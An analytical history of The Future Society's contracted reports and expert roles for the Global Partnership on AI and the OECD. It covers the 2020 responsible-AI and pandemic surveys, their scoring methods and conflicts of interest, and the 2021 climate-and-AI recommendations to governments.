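# The Future Society's work for the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD

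## The Future Society, GPAI and the OECD up to the summer of 2020

The Future Society (TFS) is a non-profit institute that studies AI policy and advises governments on it. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative in which appointed experts carry out projects on the responsible use of AI. Fifteen members launched it in June 2020, with a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. Within months GPAI had commissioned two reports from TFS, and people from TFS later held seats on GPAI and OECD expert bodies. In EU law, GPAI instead stands for "general-purpose AI", a class of models unrelated to the partnership.

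Nicolas Miailhe co-founded TFS in 2014 and incubated it at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the OECD's biography *Nicolas Miailhe*. He was its president throughout the years to 2020, and in early 2018 Cyrus Hodes directed its AI policy programme, the AI Initiative. The institute incorporated in 2016 and became a tax-exempt US charity in May 2017. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, its income comes from philanthropic donations and from service contracts with governments and intergovernmental organisations, and the governments it has advised include Ghana, Tunisia and Rwanda. Named donors are easier to find for later years. For 2021, InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society* lists grants of €101,592 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and €74,075 from the Minderoo Foundation.

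### What the OECD can do about AI

The OECD's main instrument on AI is a Recommendation of its Council, where member governments are represented. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment that is not legally binding. The OECD does not regulate AI and cannot penalise governments or companies that ignore the text.

The OECD can collect evidence and give advice. By mid-2020 it ran an online AI Policy Observatory with data on AI trends and policies in around 60 countries. Today a working party of national officials directs its work on AI policy, advised by an informal network of specialists from government, business, universities and civil society. Governments nominate many of the specialists, as do recognised business, trade union, civil society and technical groups, and OECD staff add others to fill gaps. Members of the network can argue for a position, but governments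 make the decisions.

The Recommendation on AI dates from May 2019, and its contents are usually called the OECD AI Principles. Half of the text consists of five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems. AI should benefit people and the planet. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge the outcome. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, and the people behind them should be accountable for how they work. In the other half, the OECD recommends that governments invest in research, foster data and infrastructure, adapt their rules and allow controlled experiments, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. Several of the duties carry the qualifier "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of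 art", which gives whoever applies them a good deal of discretion.

The Principles spread quickly, although they are not legally binding. *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, an OECD blog post from the day of GPAI's first virtual meeting, reports that all 37 OECD countries and seven others had adhered to them by GPAI's launch. The G20 had also based its own AI principles on them. The last recommendation also asks governments to encourage open initiatives that build long-term expertise on AI, and Canada and France were already planning one.

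### From study group to partnership

President Emmanuel Macron had raised the idea of an international panel in March 2018, when he presented France's AI strategy. In June, France and Canada jointly proposed it in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). They wanted an "international study group" of government experts and independent specialists, with a small permanent staff, to analyse the science of AI and its social effects. A task force was to recommend the group's scope and governance by the end of the year.

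In December 2018 the study group became the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose scientists assess climate research for governments. Under the mandate that Canada's Prime Minister published, the panel would write "reports and assessments, at the request of its members" and set up working groups.

More of the design became public in May 2019, when ministers from Canada and France released a declaration of shared values. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union as having expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 country missing. A draft organisation sheet, the French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*,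 already shows a yearly high-level meeting, a steering committee, working groups, a plenary of experts and a secretariat. Under the draft, participating countries would also "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel, which was bolder than what followed.

The two governments had planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. Instead, they formally proposed it there under its new name, the Global Partnership on AI, and the other G7 leaders welcomed the OECD's offer of support. Macron announced in October that the partnership would have centres of expertise in Paris and Montréal and a secretariat at the OECD. According to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's repost of the launch announcement, G7 science and technology ministers agreed in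 May 2020 to go ahead. The partnership launched on 15 June. Its founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

GPAI's purpose had changed along with its name. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the members promised research and "applied activities" to close the gap between theory and practice, and they asked the experts to look immediately at how AI could help with COVID-19. GPAI still undertook to assess scientific, technical and socio-economic information on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", wording very close to the IPCC's description of its own role. But it now also needed people to carry out projects, and because its experts were volunteers,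 there was room for outside contractors.

### How GPAI worked, and what its reports weigh

Ministers from the member countries formed the Council, which set the direction and made the final decisions. A Steering Committee of government and non-government representatives sat below it and drew up work plans. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives the number of experts as between 100 and 150. They met in a plenary at least once a year and worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

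The secretariat at the OECD served GPAI's Council and Steering Committee, while two centres of expertise served the experts. CEIMIA, in Montréal, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. The centre at Inria, the French computer science institute in Paris, supported the other two groups. Canada committed up to C$15 million over five years to the Montréal centre, as Science|Business reported in *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. The OECD also attended GPAI's meetings as a permanent observer, but it did not run the projects. The two organisations stayed separate until July 2024, when they combined their AI work under the GPAI name.

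GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) set out the legal position most fully. The Council approved this version in November 2022, so some details may differ from the rules of 2020. Membership creates no "legally binding rights or obligations" in domestic or international law. GPAI focuses on applying the OECD AI Principles and leaves writing new norms to others. Every publication must carry a disclaimer stating whose views it contains and another stating that these are not the views of the OECD or its members. Only the working groups' experts are responsible for what their groups publish. Ministers are to welcome and discuss the results and may issue recommendations based on them, but no rule obliges a government to act on a GPAI report or respond to it.

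People and organisations could contribute to this work in several roles, which differed in pay and in responsibility for the text. A *contractor* is an outside organisation that GPAI engages for a defined piece of work. TFS was a contractor in the autumn of 2020, when the co-chairs of the Responsible AI Working Group, Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila, gave it a mandate to survey the field. In their foreword to TFS's report, they wrote that TFS had acted independently of the group while consulting its members.

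GPAI selects each *appointed expert* as an individual, for a three-year term. Experts do not represent their employer or country. GPAI does not pay them, and in 2021 it expected them to contribute about six to eight hours a month. An *observer* attends meetings and may speak when the chair invites it, but takes no part in decisions. Some observers represent an international organisation, and others joined because a working group lacked their knowledge.

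A *project co-lead* is an appointed expert who shares charge of one project. Under the 2022 rules, a working group picks at least three leads for each project, and all of them must approve what it publishes. They may bring in outside people or organisations to do the work if the publication describes the outsiders' part. A co-lead can therefore be responsible for a report that somebody else wrote. These definitions do not prevent the head of a contractor from also being an appointed expert, but the rules require experts to stand aside from decisions in which they have an interest.

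### What the institute did before the launch

TFS was already working on international AI policy when Canada and France made their proposal. It had held an online debate in five languages on how to govern AI, with partners including the engineering association IEEE, the French data protection authority and the Tencent Research Institute. About 2,200 people took part, according to TFS's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its closer links to the OECD and GPAI came through an expert group, an article and a conference in Dubai.

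The expert group is the best documented. In 2018 and early 2019 the OECD gathered specialists to draft what became the AI Principles, and it has published their names. It lists Miailhe as one of thirteen invited experts among 55 members. The list gives his affiliation as the AI Initiative, TFS's programme, and does not mention TFS itself. Hodes was also a member, but he held the United Arab Emirates' seat as an adviser to its minister for AI, so his place does not count as one for TFS.

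The OECD states that this group's proposal formed the basis of the Principles. Miailhe was therefore involved in preparing them, but his individual contribution is unknown, and no wording in the Principles can be traced to him or to TFS. The Mexican telecoms commissioner Javier Juárez Mojica, who helped to lead the subgroup on the definition of AI, reported to his agency on the meeting of 8 and 9 February 2019 in Dubai. He describes an exhaustive review of the text that ended in general approval, and attributes no passage to any other member (Juárez Mojica, 2019).

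In *AI & Global Governance*, written for the United Nations University and dated 20 December 2018, Miailhe (2018) also argued for an international panel. He held that AI resembles climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, and that governments need a shared base of facts before they can agree on rules. He thought an AI panel would have to improve on the IPCC, which critics had faulted for imprecision about uncertainty and for too little sensitivity to political and cultural context. It would also need to be more open to civil society and to scrutinise work outside scientific journals more carefully, since much writing on AI appears there and its quality varies widely.

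The article's date matters for any claim of influence, because it supports a panel that Canada and France had already announced earlier that month. Miailhe himself credits Macron with the proposal. The Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus also recommended a body like the IPCC in *Making Sense of AI* (2019), and suggested developing the Franco-Canadian proposal in that direction.

The Dubai conference was closer to GPAI's design. On 10 February 2018, almost 100 people met there for the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable, part of the World Government Summit, an annual event in the UAE. Accounts of TFS's role differ. The Future Society's press release, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), describes TFS as "invited to contribute" to an event that the UAE minister led. A workshop proposal later that year, the Internet Governance Forum's *Maturing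 efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018), states that TFS "led the organisation" on a commission from the minister. Futurism, a technology news site, named both as organisers. TFS clearly helped to run the day, though the press release, which flatters the host, may understate its share, and the proposal may overstate it to promote the workshop.

The roundtable met again on 10 February 2019, the day after the OECD expert group finished meeting at the same venue. *The Future Society*, a profile of the institute on the non-profit jobs site Idealist, lists this event too among the forums it organised. Some 250 experts divided into groups on fourteen topics, with background papers and two rounds of preparatory calls. One topic was "IP AI: International Cooperation on the Global Governance of AI". "IP AI" almost certainly refers to the International Panel on AI, whose mandate Canada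 and France had published two months earlier. The future GPAI was therefore on the agenda of a forum that TFS helped to organise.

No public record has surfaced of what the table on international cooperation concluded, or of whether any French or Canadian official sat at it. Juárez Mojica's report lists the topics, but he attended four other tables. Havrda (2019), who chaired a subcommittee on economic change, wrote up the event in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*, but his main points concern medium-term risks and joint research on advanced AI, not the panel.

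Neither TFS nor the roundtable appears in the governments' own papers: the statement of June 2018, the mandate of that December, the announcement of May 2019 and the founders' joint statement of 2020. The mandate, which predates the second Dubai meeting, already provided for expert reports and working groups. The steering committee and the expert plenary became public three months after that meeting, so suggestions made in Dubai could have reached Paris or Ottawa in time. But the two governments had asked their own task force to design the panel in June 2018, and its work would explain these features just as well.

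## The two reports GPAI commissioned for its first summit, 2020

GPAI's experts began meeting in the summer of 2020, with the first summit due in December. Two expert groups decided to start by surveying existing work, and both hired TFS to do it. The Responsible AI Working Group wanted a survey of projects that promote responsible AI. Its AI and Pandemic Response Subgroup, formed in July at GPAI's request, wanted one of AI tools against COVID-19.

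### The tenders

Both groups put the work out to public tender. The Operations Research Society of New Zealand advertised the two jobs on 10 September 2020 in *Two Funded Reviews of AI Initiatives*. No fee for either contract has been found.

The working group received nine proposals by its deadline of 20 September. A nine-member steering committee judged them in two rounds and chose TFS on 28 September, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). The pandemic subgroup announced a separate competitive tender, with a deadline of 29 September, in the blog post *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's Pandemic Response* (2020). It received five proposals and chose TFS on 5 October after one round, according to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020).

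TFS delivered both reports on 23 November, just over seven weeks after the kick-off meeting for the first and just under seven weeks after the one for the second. Five people served on both teams, including Miailhe, who was research director of each. The working group saw a draft of its report on 27 October, 25 days after work began.

### The catalogue of responsible AI projects

The OECD's website now carries the first report as The Future Society's *Areas for future action in the responsible AI ecosystem*. The page is dated 18 May 2025, but the report is from November 2020.

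The report is based on a catalogue of "initiatives", which TFS defined as deliberate attempts to create formal or informal mechanisms that affect how people in a community behave. Examples include laws, sets of guidelines, regular conferences and software tools. The analysts started with three published inventories of AI principles and ethics guidelines. They added the working group's background papers and TFS's earlier mapping, searched for projects in countries with few entries, and asked the group's members for more initiatives.

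By 11 November the catalogue held 214 initiatives from 38 countries and regions. TFS put 120 under ethics (principles and guidelines) and 117 under governance (standards, audits, risk assessments and similar tools). A third category, social good, held 52 applied projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals for human welfare and the environment that UN members adopted in 2015. The three counts add up to 289 because many initiatives belong to more than one category.

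The average ethics initiative dated from April 2018, the average governance initiative from November 2018 and the average social good project from February 2019. The Future Society interpreted these dates as a shift from principles to practice. That may be right, but it started from inventories of principles published in 2019 and 2020, which would have supplied older ethics documents even without such a shift.

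Over 58% of the initiatives came from Europe and North America and only 1.4%, or three, from Africa. Emerging and developing economies other than China contributed 19. Fourteen of these (74%) were social good projects, compared with 24% of the whole catalogue. TFS warned that poorer countries might be slow to adopt responsible AI if they had such a small part in writing the principles and rules.

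TFS acknowledged that its own reach had shaped these numbers, leaving significant gaps for African, Arabic, Central and Eastern European and South-East Asian projects. The team could read eight languages, including Chinese and Japanese but not Arabic, Portuguese or any African language, and it had only a few days to fill the gaps before scoring began. The 1.4% is therefore Africa's share of the catalogue, and its real share of such work could be much higher.

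### How 214 became thirty

TFS then looked for the projects with most to offer GPAI. It scored them on four criteria, built from 23 indicators:

- potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives (five indicators, including sector and cross-border collaboration)
- diversity and inclusiveness (seven, including country of origin and ease of access)
- effectiveness and fit with the SDGs and the OECD AI Principles (five)
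- maturity and potential for adoption (six, including budget and stage of development)

Each criterion carried a score from 0 to 5.

| Step | Test | Initiatives left |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | None | 214 |
| Preliminary round | At least 7 out of 10 on the first two criteria | 64 |
| Granular round | More than 15 out of 20 on all four criteria | 35 |
| Overlap check | Not too similar to a higher-scoring initiative | 30 |

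The starting figure is slightly inaccurate. The Future Society explains in a footnote that it scored the 207 initiatives that were in the catalogue on 22 October, so initiatives added later could not be selected.

The indicators come from development aid evaluation, which separates a project's resources and activities from its direct outputs and eventual outcomes. Fifteen of the 23 measure resources and activities. Only two count as outcomes, and one of those is the project's category (ethics, governance or social good), which is not an outcome. TFS said it used so few because most of the projects were too young to have produced results. A high score therefore showed that a project was well connected and had suitable aims, but gave little evidence of whether it worked.

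Project AIMS (Artificial Intelligence Against Modern Slavery) was building software to read the statements in which companies explain how they keep slavery out of their supply chains. The project had started in June 2020, and the software was still a prototype, tested on statements from Australia and the United Kingdom. The project aimed to cut the hour a volunteer needed to assess a statement by 90% and to raise accuracy from 68% to 90%.

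To reach the shortlist, AIMS must have earned at least 7 out of 10 in the first round and more than 15 out of 20 in the second. The published entry contains a paragraph on each criterion but no scores, so readers can't tell how many points the five-month-old prototype received for maturity. According to the entry, AIMS has a global, gender-balanced team, relates to the SDG on decent work, respects all the OECD AI Principles, and has "high potential" for expansion.

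TFS published one check on its scoring, a correlation of 0.36 between the preliminary and granular scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. TFS took the result as support for the preliminary scores and as evidence that the extra research was worthwhile. It is better evidence for the extra research, because the preliminary scores account for roughly 13% of the variation in the granular ones (0.36 squared is about 0.13).

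Even that correlation is hard to interpret. Only the 64 projects that passed the first round received granular scores, and leaving out the weakest candidates usually lowers a correlation, while using the same two criteria in both rounds raises it. If one team marks the same projects twice, agreement shows that the team is consistent, but its judgement could still be wrong both times. A bigger concern is that some of the 143 projects rejected in the first round would probably have passed the closer inspection they never got, because the link between the rounds was so loose.

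The final list looks much more international than the catalogue. Eleven of its thirty entries are cross-regional, and seven are from Europe or North America. The difference was partly deliberate, since country of origin was one of the indicators. Africa has two entries, but one of them, a drug discovery initiative, belongs to Insilico Medicine, which is based in Hong Kong.

### Four areas for action

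TFS sent the 30 projects a questionnaire about their methods and difficulties, and 25 replied. It used the answers and its own research to make nine recommendations in four areas.

The first area was priorities. TFS found that most initiatives were too broad. It advised the working group to regularly select issues based on their impact, urgency, the feasibility of an AI solution and the value of international work. It also recommended committees on four subjects: social media, education, drug discovery and open science, and climate change and biodiversity.

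The second area was impact. Many initiatives could not explain how their activities would lead to the results they wanted, or had no way to measure progress. TFS proposed that GPAI governments agree on a common taxonomy of responsible AI with a measurement system. Some metrics, such as energy use or fairness, would describe an AI system before release. Others would cover the system in use, such as how many people its decisions affect and how often humans intervene. A third set would measure its wider effects on society. An impact assessment method would then turn the taxonomy into audits that governments could standardise.

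For the third area, the network of organisations working on responsible AI, TFS recommended a committee on governance, a mechanism to coordinate existing initiatives, and training for policymakers. For the fourth, inclusion, it recommended that GPAI develop and spread good practice and work with bodies such as the OECD, the World Health Organization and UNESCO to gather the views of marginalised groups and the Global South.

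Most of this is advice about how GPAI should organise itself. The most ambitious idea, the measurement system, would have required governments to agree on definitions of fairness and explainability that researchers dispute.

### The pandemic report

The second study, *Responsible AI in pandemic response* (GPAI, 2020), followed a similar plan on a smaller scale. Its catalogue drew on a September survey of the subgroup's members and TFS's own research, and listed 93 initiatives from 20 countries and regions. Of these, 65 were AI tools and applications and 19 were platforms for sharing data or organising research. The other nine were ethical frameworks and governance measures, which TFS left out of the scoring because the subgroup cared more about tools.

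Two pairs of AI policy researchers and medical experts scored the remaining 84 for relevance and for availability, adoption and feasibility. This design was stronger than the first study's because it included a second opinion, although TFS did not report how often the pairs agreed. The 30 with the highest scores made the shortlist. TFS added six more to cover functions missing from the top 30, and assessed all 36 against four further criteria, including credibility and whether GPAI could make a difference to them.

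The haste led to some inconsistencies. The number of initiatives scored is 84 in most passages but 88 in one, and a table of the 36 shortlisted projects contains 37. TFS excluded some projects because methods such as Monte Carlo simulation are arguably not AI, yet it shortlisted a paper on face masks whose summary describes only an epidemic model and a Monte Carlo simulation.

TFS identified four features that promising projects had in common:

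- They practised open science. DeepMind, for instance, published AlphaFold's predicted structures for several proteins of the virus.
- They sped up processes that the pandemic had overloaded, such as reviewing papers or reading chest scans.
- They brought together different disciplines and sectors.
- They could be reused in a future pandemic.

TFS said these features were factors in "present, and likely future, success", which goes further than the evidence. Most of the projects were only months old, and TFS did not compare them with failed projects. The finding on reuse is also partly circular, because projects had already earned points for relevance to future pandemics.

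The evidence on obstacles is stronger, because project leaders described them directly. Developers of scanning tools complained that US regulators could take up to a month to approve new data for retraining an algorithm. Privacy rules differed between countries, and data on the new virus were scarce and came mostly from richer countries. Projects also faced public distrust. COVI, a Canadian contact-tracing app that used machine learning, collected more sensitive data than most of its rivals and was less accepted. A second example of distrust is less certain. According to the main text, the makers of a Mexican scanning tool could not convince local hospitals to use it, but according to the appendix, several hospitals had adopted it.

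TFS's four main recommendations were that the subgroup help shape a global framework for health data, support a central portal for pandemic research, address public distrust of AI tools and vaccines, and set up task forces to carry out the other three. GPAI counted 17 sub-recommendations under these headings. The portal was to combine literature, databases, AI models, a directory of projects and experts, funding opportunities and a discussion forum.

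### The contractor's own projects

At least three of the shortlisted projects involved TFS. The first report included Project AIMS and the Dubai roundtable on AI governance, which TFS had helped to run. The pandemic report included CAIAC, a platform meant to bring together evidence on COVID-19 for decision-makers.

The Future Society disclosed these links unevenly. It named itself as one of four organisations behind AIMS. It named the World Government Summit as the roundtable's organiser and mentioned itself only as "TFS", in a list of key institutes. In the GPAI pandemic report it disclosed its partnership in CAIAC, but also presented the project as a model of collaboration while the prototype was unfinished.

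The commissioning groups had similar ties. A review by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was on the first shortlist, and the centre's Roger Taylor was a member of the working group. BenevolentAI was on the second, and its Joanna Shields sat on the pandemic subgroup. COVI came from Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio directed. The subgroup was also linked to its contractor through Hodes, who attended for TFS's AI Initiative, a partner in CAIAC. As an observer, he should have had no vote on the contract.

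Neither the two reports nor GPAI's two accounts of the process mention a rule that analysts must stand aside when their own organisation's project is scored. GPAI's 2022 terms of reference require this of experts, but nothing indicates that a similar rule bound contractors in 2020. No evidence has emerged that TFS inflated the scores of its own projects, but readers cannot rule it out because the scores were not published. TFS could easily have avoided the doubt by leaving its projects out or letting the steering committee score them. A place on the list brought visibility but no money, so the stakes were modest.

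### What the experts took up

The pandemic subgroup voted on TFS's recommendations straight after delivery, with members rating each one from 1 to 5 in an online survey. GPAI reports 12 replies out of 21 in one passage and 13 in another. The higher figure dates from the morning of 27 November, so a late reply probably explains the difference.

The vote set three priorities for the subgroup. It would work with other GPAI groups towards a global health data framework. It would encourage the use of tools such as contact-tracing apps by explaining to the public how they work and handle data. It would also consider direct support for projects that could bring quick relief, an idea TFS had mentioned briefly before its formal recommendations. The central portal was not among the priorities, but GPAI (2021) planned to turn the catalogue into a "living repository".

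TFS clearly had an influence here, though not the only one. The subgroup had discussed the main obstacles to using AI against pandemics on 17 September, before it hired anyone, and its members had named biased and scarce data as major barriers.

The Responsible AI Working Group created five committees on the same subjects that TFS had recommended, but the ideas may not all have come from TFS. According to GPAI, Bengio and Chatila raised the possibility of new committees on 5 October, at the meeting where TFS first presented its work plan. On 8 November they invited members to join the five committees, citing both earlier discussions and TFS's preliminary recommendations. TFS itself wrote that the working group had identified the four thematic subjects, including climate, which became a full GPAI project in 2021. TFS did not credit the working group with the fifth subject, governance, so that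 committee is the most likely of the five to have been TFS's idea.

The working group credited TFS most clearly on a smaller item, when it promised to collect the views of marginalised groups together with the OECD, the World Health Organization and UNESCO, "following a recommendation made by TFS". It also accepted the advice on good practice in diversity, but as a medium- and long-term task.

The taxonomy and the impact assessment method had the least influence on the working group's plans. The group described three of TFS's four areas as especially relevant, but not the one that contained these two proposals. Neither appears in its plans for the following months or in its long-term vision. The closest substitute was a line in the governance committee's remit that allowed it to work on certification, assessment and audits of AI systems. For practical guidance on trustworthy AI, the group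 intended to coordinate with an OECD expert group that was already collecting standards, codes of conduct and technical tools.

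## Climate recommendations and the pandemic repository, 2021 to 2023

At the start of 2021, GPAI had a new committee on climate action and biodiversity and TFS's catalogue of AI tools against COVID-19. The committee produced a series of reports on AI and the environment. Other organisations did most of the writing, and Miailhe helped direct the work as a GPAI expert. TFS was again the contractor for the pandemic work, which turned the catalogue into an online repository.

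### Who wrote the climate report

*Climate Change and AI* (2021) made 48 recommendations to governments on using AI against climate change and on limiting AI's own emissions. Its four lead authors were Peter Clutton-Brock of the Centre for AI & Climate, and David Rolnick, Priya Donti and Lynn Kaack of Climate Change AI. Both organisations are non-profits that specialise in the subject. Three more members of Climate Change AI are credited as project authors.

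Miailhe and Raja Chatila led the GPAI steering group that oversaw the drafting. Cyrus Hodes, by then listed with the company Viento.ai, sat on it as an invited specialist. Johannes Leon Kirnberger, listed with the OECD and TFS, and two people from CEIMIA provided project support.

The two climate organisations developed this report on commission from GPAI, according to Climate Change AI's press release, *Climate Change and AI* (2021). In GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021), the working group thanks the four lead authors by name for developing the text. The report is easily mistaken for TFS's because Miailhe signed the foreword with Chatila and the press release quotes him as TFS's founder and president. It makes little use of TFS's earlier work, citing the institute's 2020 report on responsible AI and an article on the SDGs that Miailhe co-wrote.

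Miailhe was a full member of GPAI's Data Governance Working Group but only an observer in the Responsible AI Working Group, which ran the climate project.

The recommendations were presented on 8 November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. According to the OECD blog post *A responsible AI strategy for climate action* (2021), this was a preliminary version that the working group was due to adopt at GPAI's Paris summit a few days later. The OECD reposted the summary as *Climate Change and AI Recommendations for Government Action* (2025), which can make the recommendations look more recent than they are.

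### Why governments should step in

In the foreword, Chatila and Miailhe base the case for public money on a market failure. Polluters do not pay the full cost of the greenhouse gases they emit, so a tool that cuts emissions earns its maker less than it is worth to society. AI developers can choose among many kinds of work, and they tend to choose what pays better. The same problem occurs within agriculture, where interest in AI has grown rapidly but much of it is aimed at raising profits, sometimes at the expense of cutting emissions.

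Clutton-Brock and colleagues found practical obstacles at every stage from research to use, so money alone would not be enough. The necessary data often do not exist, or private companies hold them and see more risk than benefit in sharing. Even when data are available, cleaning and labelling them is often said to take 70 to 80% of the time on a machine learning project.

A research proposal to apply an existing AI method to a climate problem can fall outside the scope of both AI and climate funding programmes. AI programmes favour new methods, while climate programmes fund work in particular sectors such as transport or energy.

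Deployment is hard because many of the relevant industries are heavily regulated and run on old equipment. Electricity markets, for example, often require generators to forecast their output several hours ahead, which is difficult for wind and solar farms. Start-ups also struggle to turn a successful pilot into steady income, and investors are aware of this difficulty.

### How AI adds to emissions

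The authors distinguish three ways in which AI raises emissions:

- **Computing.** Training and running a model uses electricity, and making the hardware causes emissions of its own. The total depends on the method, the machines and how clean the power supply is.
- **Use in polluting activities.** Oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract more fuel. Personalised advertising may also increase consumption.
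- **Wider changes in behaviour.** Self-driving cars could use less fuel per kilometre and still raise total emissions, if easier driving leads people to drive more.

*Climate Change and AI: Recommendations for Government Action* said it was plausible that AI's uses did much more harm to the climate than its computing, although good data were lacking. Computing gets more attention because it is easier to measure, and some companies may prefer to talk about efficient data centres than about their work for oil producers. The report came out a year before ChatGPT set off a boom in data centre construction, so the balance may have shifted since.

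Accounting rules make the problem worse. Companies sort their emissions into scope 1 (from their own operations), scope 2 (from the energy they buy) and scope 3 (from suppliers and the use of their products). A company that runs AI on its own servers counts the electricity under scope 2. If it rents the same computing power from a cloud provider, the emissions can move to scope 3, where reporting is often weaker.

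### The 48 recommendations

| Theme | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and digital infrastructure | 6 | Data task forces for energy, transport and other sectors |
| Research and innovation funding | 8 | Fund projects for their climate impact, not their technology |
| Deployment | 5 | Put AI experts in government climate teams |
| Reducing AI's harm to the climate | 4 | No direct public funding for AI that runs counter to climate goals |
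| Responsible use | 3 | Pay civil society members who sit on task forces |
| Measuring AI's overall impact | 5 | Report emissions over the life of AI systems |
| Skills and capacity | 8 | Second AI experts to climate-relevant industries |
| International collaboration | 9 | An AI-for-Climate Partnership |

Nineteen of the 48 recommendations (the first three rows) are about increasing the use of AI in climate work. Only four deal directly with reducing AI's harm, though the five on measurement would support them.

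Many of the recommendations are broad, but some describe a mechanism. One is for governments to invest in start-ups alongside regulated companies such as grid operators, which otherwise have little reason to take risks on a start-up's software. The companies would own shares in the start-ups and gain if the products succeed. Private investors would then have more confidence that somebody will use the products.

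Another recommendation is that most public money for making AI more energy-efficient should come from AI programmes, leaving climate funds for other things. The reason is that this work requires new algorithms, which AI research groups already develop and AI funders can already pay for.

The proposal on life-cycle emissions is the most detailed. Data centre operators would report how much of their load comes from AI, divided into developing, training and running models. Organisations that use AI would report how much computing power they needed, where and when they used it, how often they retrained the system and how many times they ran it. They would also estimate the effects of the application itself. The proposal includes a caveat that the cost of such an assessment might exceed the benefit for many systems, but it leaves open where to draw the line.

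### One case from bottleneck to remedy

Thirteen case studies accompany the recommendations. In one, National Grid ESO, which balanced Britain's electricity system at the time, wanted better demand forecasts. Supply and demand must match almost perfectly at every moment, but power stations need minutes or hours to respond to a request. Balancing the system gets harder as wind and solar power grow.

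The company worked with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, and tried more than 500 variants of a transformer, a type of neural network. The best version had an average error of 200 megawatts when forecasting 30 minutes ahead, a third of the old system's error. When forecasting 48 hours ahead, its average error was 450 megawatts, half that of the old system. The control room adopted the new forecasts.

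Clutton-Brock and colleagues then asked what stops other grids from doing the same. Data on weather and national demand are patchy, and patterns in one country do not always hold in another. Grid operators are wary of sharing their models and code. Network companies have little incentive to forecast better, and regulators may not realise how much money better forecasting could save.

The paper's remedy in this case is better standards for sharing demand data. A task force modelled on Britain's Energy Data Taskforce would establish which data exist, who may use them and what discourages sharing, and would then propose rules. This would help with the first obstacle, but an operator with good data and no reward for accuracy might still do nothing. Changing that would take new market rules, which the paper discusses under deployment. The paper doesn't estimate the emissions that the British forecasts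 saved, so the case is better evidence that the method works than that it helps the climate.

### How far to trust it

The paper's main points were drafted from its authors' earlier research and that of other experts, then put to a workshop of 50 people from different regions and industries. Those thanked for their input include staff of the African Development Bank, the International Energy Agency and the India Smart Grid Forum. GPAI's working groups also commented on drafts. The paper does not record what people objected to or what changed as a result, so it is hard to know how much the consultation mattered.

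The case studies came from an open call, and the entries were then filtered and supplemented to favour mature technology and a spread of sectors and regions. That is a reasonable way to illustrate what AI can do, but it leaves out the failures. Several of the headline savings, including the 30 to 40% cut in cooling energy at Google's data centres, have no cited source.

Critics of AI-for-climate projects argue that they distract from simpler measures and help technology companies look green. The climate recommendations largely accept this criticism, warning against "techno-solutionism" and citing a 2020 Greenpeace report on cloud companies' work for the oil industry. Roel Dobbe, who had co-written a critical essay on AI and climate change in 2019, was among the people consulted.

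The report recommends that applicants for AI project funding show that AI is the right tool, compare it with a simple alternative, and publish well-tested negative results. It asks governments not to fund AI for oil and gas extraction but does not call for a ban. It does not settle whether AI lowers or raises emissions overall, and it acknowledges that reliable figures for AI applications are scarce.

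Chatila and Miailhe state in the foreword that the text is "not a delivery plan". Its 48 recommendations are unranked and have no budgets or deadlines.

### What governments have done since

Emissions reporting has advanced only partly. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required most developers of new general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give the record to regulators on request but need not publish it. The rule does not cover emissions from making the hardware or from what people do with the model, so it falls well short of the life-cycle reporting that the recommendations called for. It is also unclear whether the recommendations influenced the rule, since they mention reporting requirements that the EU had already proposed.

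The AI-for-Climate Partnership was to bring governments, international organisations, businesses and charities together to coordinate projects, with GPAI as its champion. GPAI's web page *Working Group on Responsible AI*, which has entries up to December 2023, lists no such partnership among the group's projects and publications. The nearest equivalent is the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched in February 2025, but it focuses mainly on AI's own environmental footprint.

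### The environment projects of 2022 and 2023

GPAI continued the climate work under the name Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment, or RAISE. Lee Tiedrich joined Chatila and Miailhe as a third co-lead. The project produced two reports in 2022, in addition to a study with the OECD of AI's computing footprint.

*AI for Net Zero Electricity* (December 2022) was a self-assessment for power companies. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022), companies use it to check whether they have identified useful applications, trained their staff, collected suitable data, secured enough computing power and set rules for managing risk. It followed fairly directly from the 2021 finding that many companies lacked the skills and data to use AI. Booklets for transport, agriculture and basic industries were due within months, but GPAI's publication list includes none of them.

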